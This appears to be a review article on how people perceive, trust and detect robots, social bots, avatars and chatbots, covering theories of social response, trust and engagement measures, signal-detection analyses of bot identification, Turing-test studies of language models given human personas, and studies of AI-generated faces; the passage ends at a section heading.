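# How people recognise, trust and engage with robots, social bots and avatars

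## Robots, social bots and avatars: definitions, theories and measures

An artificial agent is a computer-controlled partner that people can perceive and interact with, such as an account on a social network, an animated figure on a screen or a robot in the same room. Research on how people respond to such agents spans psychology, communication studies and engineering. Most of it is about whether people notice that the partner is artificial, whether it holds their attention, whether they trust it, or whether they treat it as they would a person.

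Humanlike machines are older than research on how people interact with them. *Interactions With Robots* (Broadbent, 2017) starts with a mechanical knight that Leonardo da Vinci designed in 1495, which could sit, stand and raise its visor. The Turk, built in the late eighteenth century, appeared to be a chess-playing automaton but had a human player hiding in its base. Working robots arrived in the 1950s as programmable arms in the car industry. Social robots, designed as companions and helpers for people at close quarters, took off only in the two decades before 2017.

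### Three kinds of agent

A robot has a physical body. Paro, one of the best-known social robots on the market, is shaped like a baby harp seal, with soft fur and big eyes. It moves and makes seal noises in response to touch, light and sound, and care homes use it for company and in dementia therapy. According to Broadbent, its makers chose a seal over a cat partly because people's expectations of a seal are easier to meet. Other robots are humanoid, with a roughly human body plan, and a few are androids, built to pass for human at a glance.

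A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and that posts and replies as a person would. It has no body. For example, an account might have a first name, a holiday photograph and opinions about football, while a language model writes all its replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Siri are closely related to social bots. They differ mostly in setting, since people who open ChatGPT know that software will answer, but may not realise this when they argue about football with a stranger on social media.

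An avatar is a digital body or face, such as a figure in virtual reality that guides a patient through rehabilitation exercises. The word has a narrow and a wide sense, which causes confusion. In the narrow sense, an avatar always has a person behind it. *The Body That Speaks*, for example, reserves the term for a virtual body combined with a human speaker, and *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* contrasts the "avatar", which a person controls, with the "agent", which an algorithm controls. In the wide sense, the word covers any such figure, and Łukasik and Gut (2025), in *From robots to chatbots*, write of "autonomous avatars" that run on AI alone. If a paper that uses the narrow sense says avatars influence people more than agents do, the claim is about who is in control, but a reader used to the wide sense could easily think it is about graphics. The wide sense is more convenient,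 with "human-controlled" added wherever a person controls the avatar.

These kinds of agent also increasingly overlap. Łukasik and Gut point out that the humanoid robot Pepper can now speak through a ChatGPT module and that avatars use language models to hold conversations. An agent's individual features therefore matter more than its label for understanding how people react to it.

### Looks, behaviour, presence and belief

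Four features deserve separate treatment, because an experimenter can change each while holding the others still.

Appearance is the most obvious aspect of human-likeness. In an experiment by Gong, described in *Mobile Health Interventions*, undergraduates worked through social dilemmas with a computerised agent that took one of four forms, ranging from a humanoid robot character to an actual human face. They rated the agent as more competent and trustworthy with each step towards the human face. According to the same review, some other studies in this area did not control for attractiveness, or changed the medium (from text to animation, for example) along with the human-likeness, so their effects cannot be attributed to human-likeness alone.

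Behaviour can vary while the body stays the same. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* had a robot behave in either a human-like or a mechanical way and examined whether this changed how people explained its behaviour. *Individual's Social Perception of Virtual Avatars Embodied with Their Habitual Facial Expressions*, a study of virtual faces, separated appearance from movement more sharply. Participants saw a likeness to themselves in a figure that moved its face as they habitually do, but not in one that had their facial appearance.

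Physical presence means that the agent's body is in the room. A robot on a live video link keeps its face, voice and movements and lacks only physical presence. The distinction matters for an agent like Paro, a robotic seal, because people cannot stroke it through a screen.

Studies also differ in what participants believe about who controls the agent. Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) had participants meet virtual humans in an immersive environment and varied whether a person or a computer was supposedly controlling them. They also varied the figure's gaze, so participants' beliefs about control were not tied to how the figure behaved. Such beliefs can be wrong. Spectators of the Turk took a man for a machine, while people who meet a good social bot take a machine for a person. Researchers deliberately recreate the Turk's deception in Wizard of Oz studies, where a hidden person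 controls an agent that participants believe is autonomous. The method is common because it lets a robot converse far better than its software would allow. Broadbent notes that in research on robots for children with autism, a therapist in the same room often controls the robot. Such studies show how people treat a machine that behaves as if a human ran it, so their results may not apply to a machine that operates on its own.

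### Four accounts of why people respond socially

The boldest account is Computers Are Social Actors, which Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1990s. On this view, people apply their social habits to any machine that gives a few human-like cues, without deciding to. In an early experiment, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), computer-literate people judged a computer's performance by rules meant for humans, such as giving praise from another more weight than self-praise. They also treated different voices as different agents. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described the process as mindless, meaning that people respond this way out of habit even though they know what a computer is.

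*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) examines how little it takes for people to treat a computer as a teammate. Fifty-six undergraduates ranked twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchanged views on each with a computer, and then ranked them again. A fixed rule generated the computer's ranking from the participant's own, so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The experimenters told half of the participants that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Separately, they told half that they and the computer formed the "blue team". Sharing an evaluation made people feel more like teammates, rate the computer's information as better and friendlier, and move their final ranking closer to the computer's. The team label had no measurable effect, which is a slight problem for a theory of minimal cues because similar labels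 had worked in earlier experiments with human groups. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only where it makes people feel dependent on each other. A larger limitation is that every participant worked with a computer, so the conclusion that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one rests on a comparison with older studies of people.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that the original theory lacks explicit, testable propositions, and they try to supply some. They class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape as primary cues, each sufficient by itself to trigger a social response. Size, language, motion and a machine-like voice are secondary cues, which help but sometimes have no effect. They ranked language below a face before conversation with software became routine,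 and this ranking seems to be the part most in need of a new test.

The threshold model of social influence, developed by the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues, gives belief a much larger role. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes the model's two scales. Agency is how far people perceive a virtual figure as representing a real person, and behavioural realism is how far the figure acts as it would in the physical world. A figure influences people once the two together are high enough, so its behaviour has to be much more convincing if people believe that a program controls it than if they believe a person does. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* summarises the model as predicting that, when behaviour is equally realistic, belief in a human partner strengthens deliberate social responses but does not change automatic, low-level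 ones. For example, if a screen figure lunges forward and then asks for a favour, people should flinch equally whether they think a person or a program controls it, but should grant the favour more readily if they think it is a person. Computers Are Social Actors conflicts with the model here, because it gives no reason to expect people to grant the favour more readily to a human.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) focuses on the observer. Its three-factor theory aims to explain why people sometimes anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits such as intentions or feelings to something that is not human, and sometimes do not. The first factor is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit, which a face or a voice can encourage. The second is the wish to understand and predict the thing they are dealing with. The third is the wish for company, so people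 who lack a sense of connection to others should see more humanity in machines. Nass expected a habit shared by nearly everybody, whereas this theory predicts large differences between people facing the same agent. It also allows for half-hearted attributions. In a study that Broadbent cites, care-home residents talked about Paro feeling cold or having a rumbling tummy, but also as an artificial object.

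The intentional stance is narrower and comes from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace the electrical states of its parts (the physical stance), which would work in principle but take far too long. One could follow its program (the design stance), but the best chess machines of the time were already too complex for that. The remaining option, the intentional stance, is to assume that the machine has information and goals and work out its most rational move. Dennett presented this stance as a tool for prediction, not a claim that the computer really has beliefs. The same person can treat the machine as a rational opponent during the game and as a mechanism when it needs repair. On this account, a person who says that a robot "wants" the cup may only be predicting what it will do. According to *Intentional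 Mindset Toward Robots*, social robots are an unusual case because their makers can program them to act as if they had beliefs and desires, and treating them as if they do may make the interaction smoother.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, turned the idea into a questionnaire. They showed 106 people 34 short photo stories about iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, and asked them to move a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and a mental one (100). The average was 40.73, on the mechanical side. Averages for single stories ranged from about 10 to 78, and among the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 favoured mechanical explanations overall and 27 favoured mental ones. Marchesi and colleagues stress that the overall average differs significantly from zero, but this only rules out that practically everyone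 chose the mechanical end of the slider every time. The spread across stories is more informative because it shows that explanations changed with what the robot seemed to be doing, even though the robot stayed the same. They also tried a version with a human in place of the robot, but participants found mechanical descriptions of a person too strange for it to serve as a comparison.

The four accounts only partly conflict. Nass and Blascovich disagree about how people behave, whereas Epley and Dennett address what people attribute to a machine. Behaviour and attribution can differ, since someone can thank a machine without attributing a mind to it.

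### How researchers measure trust and engagement

Researchers measure at least two forms of trust. Subjective trust is what people report in questionnaires, usually by rating statements about an agent's honesty or competence. Behavioural trust is shown through actions, such as following advice or putting money at risk. In the desert experiment, Nass and colleagues asked participants how far they trusted the computer's information, as one item in a scale of openness to influence, and also measured how close each final ranking came to the computer's. To tell whether the trust was wise, a researcher also has to know how reliable the agent is, and can then check for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with that reliability.

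Engagement is defined and measured less consistently. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* (Oertel, Castellano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 169 papers and found the word used for interest, sustained attention, immersion and involvement, often without a clear definition. Some researchers treat engagement as a state that a person is in or not in, and others as a process in which partners start, keep up and end a connection. People can engage with the agent socially or with the task they share with it, so a child absorbed in a puzzle may be ignoring the robot that set it. Video analysis made up 33.5% of the measures, questionnaires 22.2%, analysis of speech and dialogue 16.3%, and performance data such as game scores 9.0%. Attentional engagement, which is how strongly an agent captures and holds attention, is narrower and easier to define.

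Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. They can also record pupil width, which *I Am Looking for Your Mind* used as a marker of mental effort. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltage changes at the scalp. According to *Intentional or Designed?*, Bossi and colleagues found in 2020 that EEG activity at rest predicts whether a person will read a robot's behaviour as intentional or mechanical. Because resting activity is not a reaction to the robot, it provides information mainly about the observer's leanings.

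Questionnaires and behavioural measures can disagree even within one experiment. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports a study by Lee and Nass in which undergraduates saw the opinions of fictional fellow participants in a text box, beside a stick figure or from a fully animated character. They rated the animated character as the most trustworthy but conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

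One reason for such splits is that the same act can have different motives. People may follow an agent because it seems well informed (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* describes earlier research in which computers and robots exert informational influence reliably but normative influence only under some conditions. Perhaps bare text looked like information, though Lee and Nass's result does not settle that. The distance people keep from an agent is ambiguous too. Bailenson and colleagues found that when virtual humans invaded their personal space, participants moved farthest from those that a computer supposedly controlled. The program could have disturbed them more, or they could equally have felt freer to be rude to it.

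Politeness can bias questionnaire answers. Nass and colleagues cite unpublished work by Nass, Moon and Carney in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did. Ratings that a robot collects about itself may therefore be inflated. Gaze and brain signals avoid this bias but need interpretation, since a long look may mean interest, puzzlement or unease. If the threshold model is right, we should expect measures to disagree, because some capture automatic reactions, such as a flinch, and others capture deliberate ratings.

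### Effect size, confidence interval and heterogeneity

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

A close variant, *g*, corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. A *d* of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart, which tells most readers very little. It becomes clearer as a probability. Take one person at random from each group, and suppose that scores in both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the two people's scores then has an average of dσ. Its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The chance that the person from the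 higher group scores higher is therefore

P = Φ(dσ / σ√2) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.5 this gives Φ(0.354), or about 64%. A coin toss would give 50%.

| d | d/√2 | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.566 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 76% |

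The formula applies to separate groups. When each participant meets both agents, some researchers instead divide by the spread of the differences between each participant's two scores, and the result is not comparable with the formula's.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the desert experiment, the test statistic that Nass and colleagues report for conformity, with 28 people in each group, gives a *d* of about 0.88. This means that someone who shared an evaluation with the computer would conform more than someone who did not about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for *d* runs from roughly 0.33 to 1.43, which puts that probability between 59% and 84%. The sample of 56 people is large enough to show an effect but too small to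 establish whether it is modest or very large.

Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from study to study, beyond the scatter due to chance. Meta-analysts, who pool many studies, often report it as I², the share of the observed variation that chance does not explain, or as τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. It can matter more than the average effect. If a meta-analysis finds a mean *d* of 0.3 with a τ of 0.3, about 95% of the true effects would lie between −0.29 and 0.89, so the effect would be reversed in some settings, even if the confidence interval around the mean were narrow.

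Mixed results do not prove that the true effect varies between studies, though. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* reports that about half of the studies it covers found a stronger feeling of being with a real social partner when people believed that a person controlled the virtual human. About half of the studies would also reach the usual 5% level of significance if the true effect were 0.5 in all of them and each had thirty people per group.

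## Can people tell a bot account or chat partner from a person?

Someone sorting accounts into bots and people can mistake a bot for a person or a person for a bot. An accuracy score combines both errors, so a person who is good at telling bots from people can get the same score as one who is just quick to suspect a bot. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures that ability separately from the tendency to suspect a bot.

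### Hits, false alarms and base rates

The hit rate, H, is the share of bots that the judge calls bots, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of people whom the judge calls bots. Signal detection theory assumes that each account gives the judge an impression of how bot-like it is, and that the impressions of people and of bots form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge says "bot" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

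Put the centre of the people's curve at 0, the centre of the bots' curve at d′ and the threshold at t, all in standard deviations. Then F = Φ(−t) and H = Φ(d′ − t), where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a point. If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the judge's sensitivity. It is 0 for anyone who guesses, however often they guess "bot". Bias is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves:

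c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the judge says "bot" readily. Here are two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 75% |
| False alarms | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy, half of accounts bots | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Bias c | 0 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy, 10% of accounts bots | 60% | 48% |
| Share of accusations that are right, 10% bots | 14% | 13% |

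On an even mix the judges look equally good, and their sensitivity is nearly the same. B is simply quicker to accuse.

The last row matters most outside the laboratory. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 accounts are bots. Judge A catches 60 of them but also accuses 360 of the 900 people, so only 60 of 420 accusations are right. For half the accusations to be right, A would have to accuse fewer than 7% of the people while still catching 60% of the bots. Ten per cent is a reasonable figure for a real network. *DeeProBot*, a paper on automatic detection, cites an estimate that up to 15% of Twitter users were bots. At 15%, about 21% of A's accusations would be right.

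### Twitter personas and purchased accounts

Kenny and colleagues (2022), in *Duped by Bots*, applied this theory to Twitter by asking lay participants whether each of 50 personas was a human or a bot. Sensitivity was modest, and the average threshold favoured "human". Kenny and colleagues describe this as a greater aversion to mistaking bots for humans than the reverse. That seems backwards, because a threshold that favours "human" lets more bots through, though it can still make sense where bots are rare.

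In exploratory analyses, people with stronger analytical reasoning did better, and people who reported more experience of social media did worse. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its personas predate widely available language models that can write fluent posts.

Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation*, bought likes from three traders so that they could be sure which accounts were bots. They ordered the likes for fake groups they had set up on VKontakte, the largest Russian social network, and recorded which accounts delivered them. Sixty-two students who had attended lectures on bot detection then judged a mix of these accounts and ordinary ones. The analysis excluded "I do not know" answers.

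| Grade sold | What the buyer got | Hits | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Software-made account with a minimal profile | 84% | 1.3 |
| Mid | Filled-in profile, made by software or people | 79% | 1.1 |
| High | A real user's account, stolen or bought | 41% | 0.1 |
| Live | A person paid for each task | 56% | 0.5 |

The d′ values are calculated from the hit rates and the overall false-alarm rate of 37%. Kolomeets and colleagues conclude that people can detect simple bots but not sophisticated ones. However, they define a bot as any account that somebody can hire for malicious activity, and their "sophisticated" grades are largely real people or real people's old accounts. The students' errors on these grades were therefore mostly failures to recognise that a person was for hire, and they provide little evidence about whether people can detect clever software.

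The choice of human accounts affected the results as much as the choice of bots. Students mistook 61% of accounts drawn at random from the whole network for bots, but only 7.5% of accounts belonging to verified university students. Many of the random accounts were probably empty or abandoned. Combined with the corresponding hit rates, these error rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the random accounts and about 2.0 for the verified ones. Some of the random accounts may really have been bots, in which case the 61% figure overstates the students' errors. Still, a single number for "human ability to detect bots" means little without a description of the human accounts used in the test.

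### Posts written by language models

By 2023, text generators had removed clumsy writing, one of the older signs of a bot. Copenhagen Business School's *Can you spot the bots?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 375 participants could not tell generated Twitter profiles from real ones. They thought the generated profiles were less likely to be fake than the real ones. The generated profiles also used generated pictures, so the text may not fully explain the result.

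The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* (2024) reports an experiment in which people and bots discussed politics in three four-day rounds on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The bots ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 or Claude 2, and each had one of ten personas. Participants knew that bots were present, but when asked after each round which accounts were bots and which were people, they were wrong 58% of the time. The choice of model made little or no difference to their accuracy. The bots were probably harder to identify because the 36 human participants also had personas to act out, written in the same way as the bots' instructions.

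In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) used these discussions in a survey of 1,095 people, most of them in the United States. Each person read two threads of five replies each and clicked on the replies they thought came from bots. Accuracy was again 42%.

Participants leaned towards answering "human", which could have pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from coin tossing even if they were only guessing, because most replies may have come from bots. Bots wrote about 85% of the replies in the source discussions. If the survey threads had the same mix, someone guessing at random who called 39% of replies bots would be right about 42% of the time (0.85 × 39% + 0.15 × 61%). The number of perfect scores also looks like guesswork. Fifty-four people got a whole thread right and two got both right, compared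 with about 67 and one expected from coin tossing.

The same reasoning applies to differences by sex and age. Men were right 44.4% of the time and women 41.1%, and people over 55 had the lowest score of any age group, at 39.8%. But women and older people also called fewer replies bots, which lowers the score when most replies are from bots. We can't tell from these figures whether they were less perceptive or only less suspicious.

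Participants' reasons included stiff or formal wording, grammar, punctuation, emojis, hashtags and a lack of real emotion. They also felt less comfortable with replies they thought came from bots. Since they rated their comfort after choosing, suspecting a bot may have caused the discomfort.

### People, automatic detectors and combined teams

A newer experiment tested whether people could detect bots that adapted their behaviour during the study. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed five days of data from an experimental social network with 225 accounts for people and 80 for bots, though only 86 of the people took an active part. At the end of each day, they reported accounts they suspected were bots. They earned a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether they had been right.

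The results below pool everyone's reports. Precision is the share of accusations that are right, and recall is another name for the hit rate.

| Who judged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, every report counted equally | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.584 |
| People, better reporters given more weight | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.645 |
| Best single detector after retraining on this network | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.719 |
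| Best team of detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| Best team of detectors and people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.795 |

Detectors trained only on older collections of bots had accuracies of just 0.385 to 0.558. People therefore did better than the detectors on an unfamiliar campaign, but worse once the detectors had been trained on examples of it. The weighted human score is somewhat inflated because the weights came from how well each person had done on these same bots. A platform could only approximate these weights by auditing its users' reports.

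Adding people to the best combination of detectors improved the result by only 1.8 percentage points, or about three accounts in a test of this size. Combining the two had looked promising because people and detectors hardly agreed on which accounts were bots. La Gatta and colleagues also report a voting scheme with a higher F1, the measure that combines precision and recall. They give its F1 as 0.80, but the precision and recall they list for it give 0.74.

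The human accuracy figures also transfer poorly to networks with a smaller share of bots. La Gatta and colleagues describe the test as covering all 305 accounts, but the human scores add up exactly only for 166 of them, the 80 bots and the 86 active people. In that roughly even mix, the weighted group wrongly flagged about 23% of the people as bots. With the same error rates in a network where 10% of accounts were bots, only about 20% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

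An account was more likely to be a bot if several people reported it. An account with one report had a 47% chance of being a bot, and one with four reports had an 86% chance, though only seven accounts had exactly four. Most accounts, including 38 of the bots, received no reports.

F1 scores differed widely between groups of participants, sometimes in surprising ways. Participants aged 35 or over scored 0.570, compared with 0.344 for younger people. Native English speakers scored 0.516, compared with 0.153 for the rest. People without a master's degree scored 0.542, compared with 0.068 for those with one. I would not rely much on the education result, because only 14 participants had no master's degree and the education scores are hard to reconcile with the scores for men and women, which were both around 0.45.

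### Chat partners and the Turing test

A chat lets the judge ask questions, which a profile does not. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Because the interrogator must pick one of the two as the machine, a general tendency to suspect bots does not affect accuracy, which is therefore a fair measure of sensitivity.

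Jones and Bergen (2026; results first circulated in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Conversations lasted up to five minutes. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to seem human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

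Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human in 73% of games, and LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona in 56%. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. They picked GPT-4o, also without a persona, in 21% of games, slightly less often than ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, at 23%. ELIZA's low score indicates that the interrogators were trying and could identify a weak chatbot.

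Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed some difference and read it as a sign of humanity. If they had been unable to tell the difference, as people often say of this result, they would have chosen GPT-4.5 half the time.

Later tests varied the time limit, the model and the language:

| Test | Model | Time | Interrogators correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 31% |
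| Jones and Bergen, online | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 24% |
| Jones and Bergen, online | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 35% |
| Jones and Bergen, online | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen, online | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 41% |

The 15-minute results come from *A Rigorous Turing Test* by Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026), which disputes the whole claim. They point out that Turing never set a time limit. They ran 37 untimed games in person at a New Zealand university, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of them. Turing's yardstick was a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, so they ran that too, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games.

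The model and its instructions are a likelier explanation than the unlimited time, since the games against the computer lasted only 14 minutes on average, about as long as Jones and Bergen's longer version. GPT-4-Turbo is much older than GPT-5, and its prompt asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also identified GPT-4o, without a persona, 79% of the time in five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues have shown that people can detect a particular chatbot, but this does not overturn results for better-disguised ones.

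Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit, used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and ran the game in Finnish. They expected people to win, since Finnish is scarcer in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. They asked the model to propose its own instructions instead of writing a persona themselves. They also gave it a target length based on the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way. With so few judges, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 68%, so people may still have a modest ability to tell the two apart.

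The Finnish judges' reasons show that a sensible cue can stop being reliable. They cited colloquial language as proof of a human in 23 exchanges, and were right in two and wrong in 15. They did better when they relied on knowledge of how language models work or on signs of a personal life. Segersven and Henttonen note that language had been the most reliable cue in earlier games, where people imitated members of other social groups.

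Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions. Those tricks may work, or better interrogators may be more likely to use them. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy. Students did somewhat better than online workers, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students could draw on shared campus details.

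### Calling political opponents bots

People's own views can influence which accounts they take for bots. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (Wischnewski et al., 2021), participants who knew Twitter well rated profiles with opposing opinions as more bot-like than profiles that shared their opinions. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (Yan et al., 2021), Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots.

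Both results are consistent with people needing less evidence to call an account a bot when it belongs to the other side. A partisan who judges allies as Judge A does and opponents as Judge B does would catch 75% of the opponents' bots, compared with 60% of the allies' bots, and may feel vindicated. But this partisan would also accuse 55% of the real people on the other side, and would be about equally able to tell bots from people in either group.

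Kenny and colleagues instead found that participants had greater sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling bots from people, when they judged personas with opposing views. This would mean that they examined opponents more carefully or were too lenient with allies, not only that they were quicker to call opponents bots. The two effects can occur together and are easy to confuse. La Gatta and colleagues, for example, write in one place that political bias makes people less sensitive to bots that share their views, and in another that it makes them less sensitive to bots that oppose their views. A study has to report both hits and false alarms for each side to separate the effects.

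### Does training or longer contact help?

Exposure to bots alone does not seem to improve detection much. La Gatta and colleagues found no reliable improvement over the five days of their study. Participants made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their performance stayed flat after that. People who liked and followed more bots detected them better, but this is a correlation, and they may simply have come across more bots to report. At Notre Dame, accuracy was 42% both after four days of conversation and after reading a few replies in a survey, although one figure was for accounts and the other for single posts.

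For chat partners, the fairest comparison of shorter and longer games is LLaMa-3.1-405B with its persona among online workers. Accuracy was 35% in the five-minute games and 44% in the 15-minute ones, in which people exchanged nearly three times as many messages. Chance could explain this difference, and even 44% is no better than guessing. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, which gave judges plenty of time to think, but they asked only about five questions on average and so didn't get much more evidence.

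Teaching people to spot bots has more promise. La Gatta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lees and colleagues in which the *Spot the Troll* quiz made people better at telling real social media accounts from inauthentic ones. But trolls are often people using false identities, so the benefit may not extend to detecting software. The VKontakte students had attended lectures on bots, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the lectures helped. A useful trial would give people feedback on each answer and then test them on new bots, because training based on outdated cues could leave people confident but wrong, like the Finnish judges.

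### How researchers know which accounts are bots

All these scores depend on an answer key, and some keys are much better than others. Kenny and colleagues based theirs on where two machine-learning models agreed. Their participants' "sensitivity" therefore measures agreement with those models, and a person who spotted a bot that both models had missed would have been marked wrong.

Bot detectors can score very well in development. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites a test in which Botometer, a widely used Twitter bot detector, had an AUC of 0.99, meaning it would score a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time. The same paper warns that Botometer misclassifies accounts in practice, and that this depends partly on its training data. In *Insights into elections*, a study of the 2018 United States midterms, three detectors flagged a combined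 total of 254,492 different accounts, but only eight of those accounts were flagged by all three.

The problem is worse when bots are rare. If 5% of accounts are bots, a detector that flags 90% of bots and 10% of people will flag 14% of all accounts, and about two-thirds of those will be people. Headline estimates of bot activity should therefore be treated with caution. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* lists several, including one that bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 American presidential election.

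When several human experts agree on a label, it shows that they share criteria, but those criteria may be wrong. Kolomeets and colleagues stress that many detectors are trained on labels from people and so reproduce people's mistakes. They estimate a detector's true accuracy by multiplying its accuracy on the labels by the accuracy of the labels. If a detector matches 90% of the labels and 65% of the labels are correct, this gives 58.5%. That estimate is slightly too low, because a detector that disagrees with a wrong label is right. If the errors are independent, the true figure is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35, or 62%.

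The most trustworthy records of who is a bot and who is a person come from experiments in which the researchers created the bots, as in the Notre Dame study, the five-day experiment and the Turing tests. Even there, the researchers usually have to assume that the human participants write their own answers. Temtsin and colleagues point out that researchers can't control participants' surroundings in an online test, so a "human" answer could come from a chatbot open in another window.

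## Can people tell artificial faces, voices and movements from human ones?

In studies of artificial faces and voices, researchers can usually tell whether an answer is correct because they know which items came from software. The results depend heavily on which software they used and whether anyone removed the obvious failures before testing.

### Still faces

The studies of faces below used still pictures, so nobody could talk to the face or see it move.

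Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested whether people could tell real faces from those made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. In such a system, one neural network produces pictures and another classifies pictures as generated or real. The first adjusts its output until the second can no longer separate the two. Nightingale and Farid matched 400 generated faces with 400 photographs for age, race, gender and overall appearance. When 315 people judged the faces one at a time, they were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who learned about common flaws in generated faces and received feedback after each picture, were right 59% of the time.

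A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average than real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. That is about a third of a point near the middle of the scale. Smiling makes faces look more trustworthy, but it can't explain the gap because more of the real faces were smiling.

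In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data behind the 48% accuracy figure and found that this near-chance result hid a difference between White faces and others. Participants had called 69.5% of the White generated faces real, compared with 52.2% of the White photographs. For other faces, both figures were close to 50%. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to the pictures used to train StyleGAN2, about 69% of which showed White people. In their own experiment with 124 White Americans, the corresponding figures were 65.9% and 51.1%, and sensitivity (d′) was −0.49. A negative d′ means that people noticed a difference but interpreted it the wrong way round, much like the interrogators who usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human.

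To find out what misled the judges, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces on 14 attributes, without saying that any were artificial. Judges took faces for human when they looked well-proportioned, familiar and unmemorable, and the generated faces had more of all three qualities than the real ones. Proportions misled judges most. Judges were rightly suspicious of attractive and symmetrical faces, but this did not make up for their other errors. They also distrusted smooth skin, but this helped little with these pictures.

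A simple machine-learning model that used only these ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. People could therefore see the clues but weighted them wrongly. The comparison favours the model a little, though, because it learned from labelled examples and the human judges had none.

It now looks doubtful that artificial faces seem real because they are unusually average. Miller and colleagues suspect that the generator produces such faces because it favours common features, but Ivory and Nightingale (2026) found that averageness did not reliably predict how real faces from StyleGAN2 and a newer generator looked.

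### Newer generators are not always harder to spot

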